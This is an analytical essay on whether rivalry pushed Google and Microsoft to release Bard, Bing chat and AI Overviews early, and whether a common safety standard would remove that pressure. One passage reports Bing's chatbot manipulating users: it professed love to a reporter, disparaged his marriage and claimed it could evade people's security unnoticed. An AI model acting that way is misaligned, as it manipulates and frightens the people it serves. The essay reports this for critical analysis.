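# Competitive pressure on large technology companies to release AI early, and whether safety standards could remove it

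## How search earns money, and what a safety standard is

Technology companies mostly decide for themselves when an AI system is ready for the public. When one company offers a product that could draw customers away from another, the second may release its own system sooner than its staff think wise, because customers can leave while it continues testing. Web search is the usual example. Google, the main business of the holding company Alphabet, has long handled most of the world's searches. OpenAI, then a far smaller firm, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot the following February. An incumbent, such as Google in search, already holds a large share of a market, while a challenger has little or no share and is trying to win customers.

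One proposed remedy is a common safety standard that would require every competitor to meet a stated level of testing or safety, so that no firm loses its market by waiting to release AI. Judging the proposal requires knowing how much money a search company risks by waiting and exactly what a standard would forbid.

### How a search page earns money

A person who types "running shoes" into Google sees links that Google's software has ranked by relevance and, above or among them, links that shops have paid for. The shops bid against one another for the words in the query. A shop typically pays only when somebody clicks on its advertisement, so search revenue is roughly the number of clicks times the price of a click. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 gives the change in both. Paid clicks rose by 6% over the year and the average cost-per-click by 7%, which multiply to growth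 of about 13%. The revenue line "Google Search & other" did grow by that much, from $198.1 billion to $224.5 billion, out of total revenue of $402.8 billion. (The line also takes in advertising in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store, so it somewhat overstates search.)

Suppose Google handles 90% of searches, as Stan (2026) reported in June 2026 in *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era*, and every search earns the same. One percentage point of the market is worth $224.5 billion divided by 90, or about $2.5 billion a year. A rival with 3% of the market would have search revenue of about $7.5 billion, on the generous assumption that it earns as much per search as Google. Winning one point from Google would raise the rival's revenue by a third and cut Google's by 1.1%, so the same $2.5 billion is thirty times as large relative to the rival's revenue as it is to Google's.

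Most of the revenue Google would lose with that point would come out of profit. Google pays browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile carriers to feature its search box, and it pays other websites to carry its advertisements. These payments, which Alphabet calls traffic acquisition costs, took 20.3% of its advertising revenue in 2025, and the rate on search alone is lower. They would fall as searches fell, but data centres and engineers would cost as much as before, at least for a while. So about $2 billion of the lost $2.5 billion would come out of an operating income of $129.0 billion, reducing it by about 1.5%. Losing ten points would reduce it by about 15%.

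These sums are crude, mainly because some searches are worth much more than others. Many advertisers bid on a search for running shoes, but hardly any bid on a search for the capital of Mongolia. A challenger that took only homework questions would therefore cost Google far less than the average suggests, while one that took shopping questions would cost it far more. Losing a single point would also matter little to a company growing this fast. Google's search revenue grew by $26.4 billion in 2025, so about five weeks of growth would make up the loss. An executive seems unlikely to rush out an unready product over that. A change of habit that took ten or thirty points would be a more serious threat, and Alphabet does describe rival products as "literally one click away" for its users.

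### What a written answer changes

A chatbot's written reply can replace the page of links where the advertisements appear. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, wrote that a summary or a dialogue then seemed to offer Google far fewer places for advertising, and that a reader who already has the answer has less reason to click on anything.

Chatbots can cost Google money in two ways. If people put their questions to ChatGPT, Google earns nothing from them. If Google writes the answer itself, it keeps the user but may earn less from the question, and the reply costs more to produce because, as Alphabet tells its investors, AI products need more computing power than its older ones. An incumbent therefore has a commercial reason, unrelated to safety, to hold back a chatbot, which makes it harder to read Google's slowness before 2022 as caution.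 Kahn reports that Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public both because it feared irresponsible or embarrassing answers and because there was no obvious way to fit a chatbot into an advertising business.

How much revenue Google loses by giving a written answer depends on the product. AI Overviews are short summaries above the ordinary links. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026) reports that a Google advertising executive said in May 2025 that searches with them earn "at the same rate" as the same searches without. AI Mode replaces the page with a conversation, and it earns less. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads* quotes Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, who told investors in October 2026 that the growth of AI Mode had held back search revenue "because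 of the lower monetization we were seeing". Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of the year, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when it reached $63.35 billion. Growth slowed in the third quarter even though the number of searches was rising faster than at any time in five years.

Schindler named currency movements as the largest cause of the slowdown, and Google did not say how much AI Mode contributed. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (2026) argues that the other causes will pass, while the effect of AI Mode will grow as more questions move into it. The author discloses that he runs a company that measures visibility inside AI answers. The argument holds only while ads in AI Mode continue to earn less, and Google is adding more of them.

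Part of the gap may come from the questions people ask rather than from the format. TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* (2026) explains that people often use AI Mode early in their research, before they are ready to buy. Advertisers pay most for people who are about to buy. The same article cites a study of almost 1,900 websites in which US online shops took in about $0.89 per visit from ads in ChatGPT, compared with $2.45 from ads in Google search. That difference may also come from who was asking and why.

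By late 2024 Google had cut the cost of producing an AI Overview by 90% in 18 months, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. But capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. Most of that spending was on servers and data centres for all of Alphabet's businesses.

So far, written answers have at most slowed the growth of Google's search revenue. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported 17% growth with both products in wide use. But even a small shortfall can hurt the share price. In the third quarter, search revenue was about $1.6 billion, or roughly 2.5%, below analysts' expectations, and Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% in a day. Search was not the only reason, since the company also spent $9 billion more cash that quarter than it took in. Even so, an executive who watches the share price can feel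 pressure without seeing customers leave in large numbers.

### What a company decides when it releases a system

Release, or deployment, means making an AI system available to people outside the company. It usually happens in stages. First, the company tests the system internally. Staff give it fixed sets of questions and count the errors, and they or hired outsiders try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. Next, the company gives access to a limited group, such as a few hundred invited testers, people on a waiting list, or users in a single country. At full release, anyone can use the system, or it becomes the default in a product that people already have. At each stage somebody has to decide that the remaining faults are acceptable, and a company in a hurry can cut any stage short.

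The line between limited access and full release is not always clear. Google described both Bard, its first public chatbot, and its first AI-written search answers as experiments. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product side of Bard, told Kahn that no known practice would eliminate false answers and that "it's why Bard launched as an experiment". Bard received 142.6 million visits in June 2023. Calling a product an experiment does warn users, and some faults appear only when many people use a system. But a rule that applied only to "full release" would still let a company offer an experiment to a very large number of people.

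Two kinds of harm are at issue. In search, the main one is false answers. Language models can produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and users may act on them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave the example of a parent looking up a child's dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and said "there's no room to get that wrong." Errors like this are frequent enough to count. Each one mostly affects the person who asked, and the company can correct many of them after release. Some also hurt the company, because people stop trusting a search engine that misleads them.

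The other kind concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The worry is that these models could have dangerous capabilities. A model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or could break into the computer systems that hospitals and banks depend on. Such an event might never happen, or might happen only once. Most of the victims would never have used the product, so the company would not see the danger in complaints or customer numbers, and a correction afterwards might come too late.

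If Google launched a chatbot that it knew made factual mistakes, then it accepted factual mistakes under pressure, but this does not establish that it would also skip testing whether a model could help with biological weapons. A company might guard most carefully against the gravest harm, or it might neglect that harm because its customers never notice it. The two issues are easy to confuse because one model can raise both. Alphabet, for example, uses its Gemini 3 model in both Google Search and a general-purpose assistant.

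### Kinds of safety standard

A simple standard for the Tylenol case might limit a search assistant to fewer than one wrong dose per 100,000 answers about medicines (an invented figure). Its effect on a company rushing to release AI would depend on whether and how it is enforced.

A standard is a voluntary commitment if the company sets the level for itself or signs a pledge with others. The company can keep to it at some cost, but can also revise it in the week a rival launches. Under a disclosure rule, the company must publish its error rate or report it to a regulator, but may release the assistant whatever the rate is. The rule relies on pressure from journalists, courts and customers who go elsewhere. If customers care more about having the new product than about the published error rate, a company that waits still loses them. Only a pre-release requirement forbids the company to release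 the assistant until it meets the level, as drug law forbids the sale of a new medicine before approval.

It also matters which companies the rule binds. Many rules apply only above a coverage threshold, set in revenue, computing power or users. A strict rule with a high threshold may exempt the challenger, in which case it is not a common standard. Enforcement can have the same effect. Alphabet warns investors that uneven enforcement may let "lesser known competitors" interpret existing laws aggressively without the scrutiny that Alphabet receives. The warning is weak evidence that this happens, because companies list even unlikely risks in that part of a filing and Alphabet has an interest in seeing its rivals watched more closely. But it is plausible, and it would undermine a standard that applies to all companies on paper.

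### The pressure argument

The argument that challengers force incumbents to release risky systems early, and that a common standard would remove that pressure, has four steps.

1. A challenger can release a risky system sooner than an incumbent would, because it has less to lose if the release goes badly: fewer customers, a less valuable name, less attention from regulators.
2. That release takes customers from the incumbent, or threatens to take enough of them that waiting looks expensive. This is undercutting, whether the challenger's advantage lies in a lower price or in less safety work.
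3. The incumbent responds by releasing its own system before it judges that system ready, or by doing less safety work than it had planned.
4. If a common standard kept every competitor from releasing below a stated level, waiting would cost the incumbent no customers, and it would wait.

The first three steps are claims about how firms behave, so evidence of what firms have done can support or contradict them. Any one of them can be false while the others are true. A challenger may launch recklessly but win few of the incumbent's customers, or it may win many while the incumbent, with 90% of the market and large profits, does not respond. Confirming step 3 requires both an early launch and some sign that the company would have waited if its rival had, because companies also rush for other reasons.

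Step 4 is a prediction that does not follow from the other three. Even if the pressure from challengers is real, a standard could fail to relieve it. For example, the standard might measure false answers when the danger lies in what the model can do, or the challenger might fall below the coverage threshold.

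## Release decisions at Google and Microsoft, 2021 to 2024

The argument that competition pushes companies to release AI early comes largely from one episode. Google kept its chatbots from the general public for more than two years, then released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Reporters at the New York Times, Bloomberg and CNBC obtained slides, recordings and internal messages from those months that show in some detail what Google's managers told one another. Many of the reporters' sources were anonymous, and some had left Google on bad terms.

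### LaMDA stays inside Google

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report syndicated by Communications Today, cites three people with knowledge of the process who said the company considered Meena too risky to release. Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021. According to The Decoder, Google's early demonstrations included searching by conversation, much as people later did with ChatGPT. Only a small number of outsiders could try LaMDA. Krawczyk, who worked on Google's voice assistant before he ran Bard, wanted to use LaMDA in the assistant, but told Kahn that its unreliable answers held the idea back.

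Some people at Google thought the company was too cautious. Hummel writes in *The Dangers Of Google's A.I. Caution* that two of its leading AI researchers warned that chatbots were the future and that executives did not take their advice.

The delay seems to have depended more on those executives' judgement than on any strict procedure. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a syndicated Bloomberg report that draws on 18 current and former workers, says that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, some cloud business and sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. In late 2020 Google also blocked a paper in which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, warned that large language models could produce abusive and discriminatory text. Both women were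 out of the company by February 2021, after disputes with it. Caution that depends on a few executives can end as soon as they change their minds, as they did in December 2022.

### December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At an all-hands meeting in December, Google employees asked whether this was a "missed opportunity" for the company, which had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would do it more harm because people have to trust its answers (CNBC, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*). Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He thought the technology was not yet good enough for a broad release, and singled out factual accuracy as the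 problem for search-like uses. He conceded that conversational answers met "a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022).

These remarks are good evidence that Google had held back on purpose, because Dean made them before Google had a chatbot launch to defend. They may not include all of Google's reasons, since an executive facing anxious staff was unlikely to volunteer that chatbots were bad for advertising. Dean also did not promise to wait. He said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

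Google had an Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included Dean and Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer. It met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald in January 2023. In a recording, Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff about a meeting between Walker and council members after ChatGPT's release. She said Walker told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track projects. She recalled his message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." Some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

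The Times reported that Pichai had declared a "code red". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back from semi-retirement to review the company's AI plans, and Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of search with chatbot features. Kahn relates that Pichai later told a Times podcast he had never issued a code red and had only asked teams to "move with urgency", but nobody has disputed the slides in which the plans appeared.

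Not everything in those slides was a response to ChatGPT. They included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and an app for viewing shoes in three dimensions, which have little to do with a rival chatbot. The council was also reviewing plans for Google's May conference within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, so some of the work must have begun before the release. For the search demonstration, Google's priorities included getting facts right, ensuring safety and eliminating misinformation. For other products, it accepted a lower standard and would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust among the technology's primary risks.

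The clearest sign of a lowered standard comes from another meeting that December. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Gennai told her group that child safety still required 100%, but that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might no longer have to reach 99%, and "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Google had set these safety standards itself and could relax them at will. Bloomberg does not give Bard's scores at launch, so Gennai's remark is evidence of what management would tolerate, which may differ from what it released. Employees also said that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments".

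### The Bard announcement

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's chatbot, Bard, in a blog post on 6 February 2023. Search Engine Land points out that this was a day before Microsoft planned to unveil a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Pichai's post included a screenshot of Bard's false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope on Earth had done so in 2004. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value, roughly 8% of what it had been worth in December, in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error.

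The mistake appeared in Google's own publicity before the public could use Bard, so no customer had relied on the answer. A quick fact-check would have caught it, which is good evidence that Google hurried the announcement, but the mistake is weak evidence about how well Google had tested the system. Google's staff were also unhappy, and at another all-hands meeting on 2 March they questioned Pichai and Krawczyk about the company's plans, after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration.

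The fall in the shares may support Dean's warning that errors hurt Google more than they hurt a startup, but investors had also punished Google for slowness. Alphabet's shares dropped 12% in the five weeks after ChatGPT's release, although technology shares in general were falling at the time. They went as low as $88, but were above $122 by the May conference, when Google showed generative AI in almost every product. Many things affect a share price, but Pichai would have found it hard to conclude from those months that investors rewarded caution.

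### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft held its event on 7 February at its headquarters in Redmond. Chief executive Satya Nadella said that the "race starts today" in search and that "We're going to move fast" (Goldman, 2023, *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). He told an interviewer that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" of search and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

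Microsoft was one of the largest companies in the world, but it was a challenger in search, where Bing had never had more than 3% of the market. On a call with investors the same day (*New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023), its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that a company with a small market share could innovate and experiment at a great pace. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for the search business, said each additional percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue.

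Nadella also predicted that the gross margin on search, the share of revenue left after direct costs, would fall permanently. He would accept an unprofitable search business for a chance to take some of Google's, according to Gelonghui's *Microsoft declared war on Google* (2023), which relays his interview with the Financial Times. Microsoft could accept this more easily than Google because it handled far fewer searches. An analyst on the investor call mentioned OpenAI's figure of a couple of cents for each chatbot query. At two cents, answering all of Google's 8.5 billion daily searches with a chatbot would have cost about $62 billion a year, when its search revenue was a little over $160 billion. Bing's share of searches was about a thirtieth of Google's, so doing the same would have cost Microsoft about $1.9 billion a year, which it could earn back by winning one percentage point of the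 market. Both sums are upper limits, because no company would send every search to a chatbot and the cost per answer soon fell. Microsoft was therefore undercutting Google commercially, regardless of what it did about safety.

Microsoft's safety work on its Bing chatbot is disputed. About ten months before Google released Bard, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with false stories, weaken people's ability to think critically and leave society with less agreement about basic facts. Three people involved in the work told the Times that Microsoft's ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of one of its largest technology ethics teams into other groups. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings, and Microsoft laid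 them off in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who headed responsible AI at Microsoft, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that key people did have access to the training data, and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Microsoft had also linked the chatbot to Bing's search results to make it more accurate.

Microsoft limited the initial release of the new Bing. *The new Bing & Edge*, a company blog post from the end of the first week, describes a preview with selected testers in more than 169 countries. People could move up the waiting list by installing the Bing app (Fortune, 2023), and Microsoft planned to admit millions within weeks. Prioritizing people who installed the app did little to restrict a risky product to careful users.

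Within about a week, users were publishing hostile conversations with the chatbot. It told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023). *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the incidents, describes how the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and told him that he and his wife did not love each other. In another exchange, it claimed it could get past people's security and privacy without their noticing. Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* also mentions reports of potentially dangerous answers. According to GeekWire, Microsoft said that problems tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and that people were using the chatbot for entertainment in ways the company "didn't fully envision".

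On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day (a turn is one question and its reply). Most users hardly noticed, since the vast majority found their answer within 5 turns. Four days later the company raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to My TechDecisions.

Microsoft corrected the fault quickly and easily, and one argument for releasing early is that it exposes such faults. Microsoft (2023) made this argument in May, when it called real-world testing and feedback "critical to our success". The argument is weaker here because the fault appeared in conversations of fifteen questions, which Microsoft could have tested without users in 169 countries. Microsoft also had a precedent in Tay, a chatbot it quickly withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist messages.

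In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term simply because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Bing's results give little support to this claim of first-mover advantage, the extra market share that a firm keeps because it released before its rivals. By July Bing's share of searches was 2.8%, essentially what it had been before the chatbot. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023) reports that Nadella testified in October, in the antitrust case against Google, that even ChatGPT had not helped Bing. He later said his challenge to Google came from "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft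 CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

### Bard's release in March

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, after the best documented internal review of any of these launches. The company had asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly received advice that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch. Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed.

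In March two reviewers from Gennai's group recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the document. She passed the edited analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

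Outsiders cannot settle who is right about her edits. But by her own account, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. Google's leaders had hoped that calling it an experiment would make the public more forgiving. Inside the company, the label also took the launch decision away from the people whose job was to assess the danger.

Google also hurried Bard's training. It paid contract workers to rate Bard's replies so that the system could learn from the ratings. One of them told the Washington Post that raters had as little as five minutes to assess a detailed answer on a subject such as the origins of the American Civil War. Several later filed a labour complaint saying that Google's contractor had fired them for speaking out about pay and deadlines. They feared that the time pressure would make Bard unsafe. Google said that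 the ratings were one of many data sources and that the dispute was between the contractor and its employees.

Some people at Google thought the checks were sufficient and considered Bard safer than competing chatbots. They may have been right, but Dean had said in December that the chatbots already available to the public had problems, so being safer than them was a lower standard than the one he had described.

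Google corrected Bard gradually. By May it had moved the chatbot to a newer model, PaLM 2, and greatly improved its answers on mathematics and programming. Krawczyk said false statements had become less common. In June Google reminded its employees not to rely on code from Bard or any other chatbot without careful review.

### AI Overviews

Google took longer to put AI-written answers into search itself. It introduced an experimental version, the Search Generative Experience, in May 2023. Users found that it copied sentences from websites without linking to them. Elizabeth Reid, who ran the project, told Kahn that such a system "doesn't actually always know where it knows things from". After a year of trials with volunteers, Google renamed the feature AI Overviews and began showing it to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024.

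Within days of the launch, users were sharing screenshots in which Google advised them to put glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, and to eat at least one small rock a day. The system had taken the glue from an old joke on Reddit and the rocks from a satirical article. Google said at the end of May that it had tried to provoke failures before the launch and had run tests on a portion of real searches, but that millions of people had asked things its testers had not. By then it had made more than a dozen changes, such as using less satire and forum material. It also reportedly cut the number of searches that produced a summary.

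Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) attributed these errors to known flaws. That seems right, since Google had known for years that language models state falsehoods with confidence. Haste is less clearly to blame. AI Overviews had a year of public trials, compared with a few weeks of staff testing for Bard, and it still gave absurd answers as soon as everyone could use it. With another six months, Google might have removed the answers about glue and rocks without making the system reliable enough for the Tylenol question that Pichai had raised the year before.

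### Whether rivals forced the launches

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and gave the best-known explanation of its change of course. In a talk that month he said Google had been "very responsible to begin with". The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) reports him saying that Google "didn't have much choice" once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had decided to release one. MIT Sloan, which also covered the talk, adds that he did not think Google had done anything wrong. He told Lazarus, who interviewed him for the Spectator, that Google had behaved responsibly by holding back its chatbots, but "you can only do that when you're the leader".

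Hinton had spent a decade at Google and knew the technology well, but he was a researcher at some distance from the executives who approved launches. The dates also do not quite fit his account. Google relaxed its fairness threshold and told executives to fast-track AI in December 2022, two months before Microsoft showed its chatbot. ChatGPT was enough to change the policy, even though it came from a company that had no search engine. Microsoft probably affected when Google announced its own chatbot. The press had reported by January that Microsoft was working on a chatbot for Bing, and Google made its announcement the day before Microsoft unveiled it.

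The evidence supports Hinton on the main point, because there is good reason to think Google would have waited without the competition. LaMDA powered Bard when it was announced (Fortune, 2023). Google was therefore releasing a version of technology it had withheld since 2021, and Dean had said two months earlier that this technology was not good enough for a broad release. Google may have improved the system over the winter, but two of its own reviewers still thought it unready in March, and the biggest change had been in the competition.

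Krawczyk offers a different explanation. He told Kahn that Google had been waiting for a signal that people were ready for this kind of conversation, and that it began to see such signals in the autumn of 2022. On this view, ChatGPT showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, so releasing one carried less reputational risk than Google had supposed. This is probably partly right, and it fits the decision to call everything an experiment, but it does not explain the hurry. If Google had merely learned that its customers were tolerant, it could have taken the summer to satisfy its reviewers, and its top lawyer would not have needed to tell executives to get in line. The distinction matters for the proposed remedy because a common standard could end the fear of losing customers to a faster rival, but could not undo what Google had learned about the public's tolerance for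 mistakes.

Pichai said in 2025 that Google's chatbot had not been ready before ChatGPT and "still had a lot of issues at that time", according to TechStory. This agrees with what he and Dean told employees in 2022, but it also flatters Google more than the alternative explanation, that the company was protecting its advertising. Hinton's emphasis has shifted slightly. His remarks in 2023 made Google's restraint sound more like a matter of conscience. In December 2025 he recalled that Google had been afraid of damaging its very good reputation after seeing what happened to Microsoft with its chatbot Tay, according to Business Insider.

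Competitive pressure explains the release of Bing's chatbot less well than it explains Bard's. Microsoft's ethicists were already writing about a planned chatbot in the spring of 2022, and that summer Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and Google had released nothing that could have forced Microsoft to act. Microsoft also had few search customers to lose and was hoping to gain more. Fear of Google's research lead had influenced Microsoft earlier, however. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI, and the exchange led Microsoft to invest in OpenAI (Confino, 2024), which later alarmed Google.

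Google's launch of AI Overviews in 2024 was linked to competition with OpenAI, but only loosely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, describes Google in 2024 as desperate to catch up with OpenAI. But no leaked message shows Google overruling its reviewers for that launch, as it did for Bard, and the launch coincided with Google's annual conference. A month later, Microsoft delayed the broad release of Recall, a Windows feature that kept a searchable record of what appeared on a user's screen, after complaints about privacy and security. Microsoft could delay Recall more easily because it was not trying to catch up with a rival product like ChatGPT.

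## Why a new firm can take risks that a large one avoids

The first step of the pressure argument is that a challenger has less to lose than an incumbent if a release goes badly. A challenger also has little existing revenue that a new product could displace.

If a new firm and a large one both launch whenever they expect to gain, the large firm can still be more careful because it has more to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot would earn $30 million and a serious failure would cost the new firm $40 million. The new firm gains on average by launching if the chance of failure is below 75%. If the large firm launched the same chatbot, $20 million of the $30 million would come out of its own search revenue, so it would gain only $10 million. With the same cost of failure, it should launch only if the chance is below 25%. If failure would cost it $200 million because it has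 more customers and a better reputation, the limit falls to 5%.

### Revenue that a new product would displace

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what a monopolist and an outside inventor would gain from an invention that lowers the cost of making a product. A monopolist whose profit rises from P to P′ gains only P′ − P. An outside inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry has no existing profit to lose, and if the cost saving is large, the royalties equal P′. Economists now call the reason for the monopolist's smaller gain the replacement effect, because part of its new profit replaces profit it already earned.

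Suppose buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $10, the best price is $55 and the profit is $2,025. The monopolist gains $1,625, while an outside inventor could collect the full $2,025. If a smaller invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist gains $225 and the outsider $400. The outsider's reward is 1.25 times the monopolist's for the large invention and 1.8 times for the small one. Arrow proved that this ratio always falls as the invention becomes more drastic. By this reasoning, Google's existing revenue should discourage it less from a product that transforms search than from one that slightly improves it.

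Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He regarded a monopoly that newcomers could challenge with their own inventions as closer to competition, and Google was in that position in 2022. In the opening example, if the challenger launches a chatbot that will take the $20 million of search revenue anyway, the incumbent cannot save that money by waiting. Whatever its own chatbot earns is then a gain, although it has to share the market.

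Existing revenue can therefore push an incumbent to release a new product sooner when competitors threaten that revenue, though it slows the incumbent when there is no threat. Nault and Vandenbosch (2000), in *Disruptive Technologies*, describe an earlier model of theirs in which an incumbent facing possible entrants should launch sooner than it would without competition, even though the new product takes sales from its old one. The incumbent may lose money at the margin to protect its lead. The replacement effect can explain why Google waited before ChatGPT's release, but not any delay after it.

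Arrow's ranking is also less likely to hold for a new product than for a cheaper way to make an old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* models a new product that is an imperfect substitute for an old one. A monopolist that invents the new product sells both and can set their prices together, whereas a newcomer has to compete with the old product's seller. In one version of the model, the monopolist has more to gain than the newcomer if and only if the new product is better than the old one. Chatbots in 2022 were worse than search at getting facts right, which would favour the newcomer, but the advantage could pass to the incumbent as chatbots improve.

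### Customers who do not want the new product

Business scholars offer a different reason for incumbents' slowness. *Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995) observed that leading companies often fall behind when technologies or markets change. Xerox, for example, let Canon create the market for small copiers. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) examined every model of disk drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994 to see which firms had led each change in technology.

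In the disk drive industry, established firms led every improvement their existing customers wanted, even when it was difficult and expensive. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on a new kind of recording head. But new firms led when drives became smaller, a change that required little new technology. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, compared with 60 for an 8-inch drive, and cost four times as much per megabyte. Minicomputer makers, who bought the larger drives, had no use for it, but desktop computer makers did because it was small and light. Smaller drives later improved enough to take the older markets too. Two-thirds of the firms making 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model, the rest were about two years late, and all eventually left the industry.

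Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985. Its marketing staff showed them to existing customers, who wanted more capacity, and executives cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 and had revenue of $113 million in its first year, mostly from a single computer maker. Seagate followed in early 1988. The leaders were listening to their customers, and Christensen concludes that they "did not fail because they became passive, arrogant, or risk-averse". He adds that a firm's fear that a new product will displace its existing sales can be self-fulfilling, because if the firm waits until rivals attack its home market, it will end up selling the new product to its old customers.

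*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) also studied disk drive makers but gave more weight to displaced sales. Igami fitted an economic model of competing firms to data from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had a strong motive to get ahead of rivals and a substantial cost advantage, but reluctance to displace their own products still explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between them and new firms. The figure depends on his model of how the firms made decisions, but it is better evidence than a few memorable cases because he estimated the opposing motives together. The result also suggests that Arrow's effect can remain large in a market that newcomers can enter.

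Google, like Seagate, held back a working product, but it answered its challenger within four months, much faster than the drive makers did. Many of ChatGPT's users must already have been Google's customers, whereas the small drives first sold to computer makers that the leading firms did not serve. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald later complained that people use "disruptive innovation" far too broadly, for any case in which a successful incumbent stumbles. In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, a challenger can delay or prevent the incumbent's response by choosing when to enter, but ChatGPT seems to have sped up Google's.

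This research on disk drives does not concern safety. A small drive held less data but did not endanger anyone, so the history helps explain which firms launch first, but not which firms test less. Early chatbots were weak at giving accurate answers, which Google's customers relied on it for, so serving those customers and avoiding harm both favoured waiting. Serving customers does not give a firm the same reason to wait when they never notice the danger, such as a chatbot helping someone build a weapon.

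### Reputation and legal scrutiny

A large firm is also more likely to have its faults noticed. If one answer in a million were dangerous, Google would give 8,500 dangerous answers a day at a volume of 8.5 billion, and journalists would soon have plenty of examples. A challenger giving ten million answers a day would produce ten, though each user would run the same risk. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) uses the volume of queries to justify assuming that large companies suffer more reputational damage, but does not measure the damage.

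Dean's remark about "reputational risk" fits this account. Microsoft's bold launch of Bing's chatbot fits it less well, because Microsoft is one of the best-known names in business. Microsoft had few search customers to lose, so what a firm could lose in a particular market may matter more than how well known it is, though one launch is not enough evidence to settle this.

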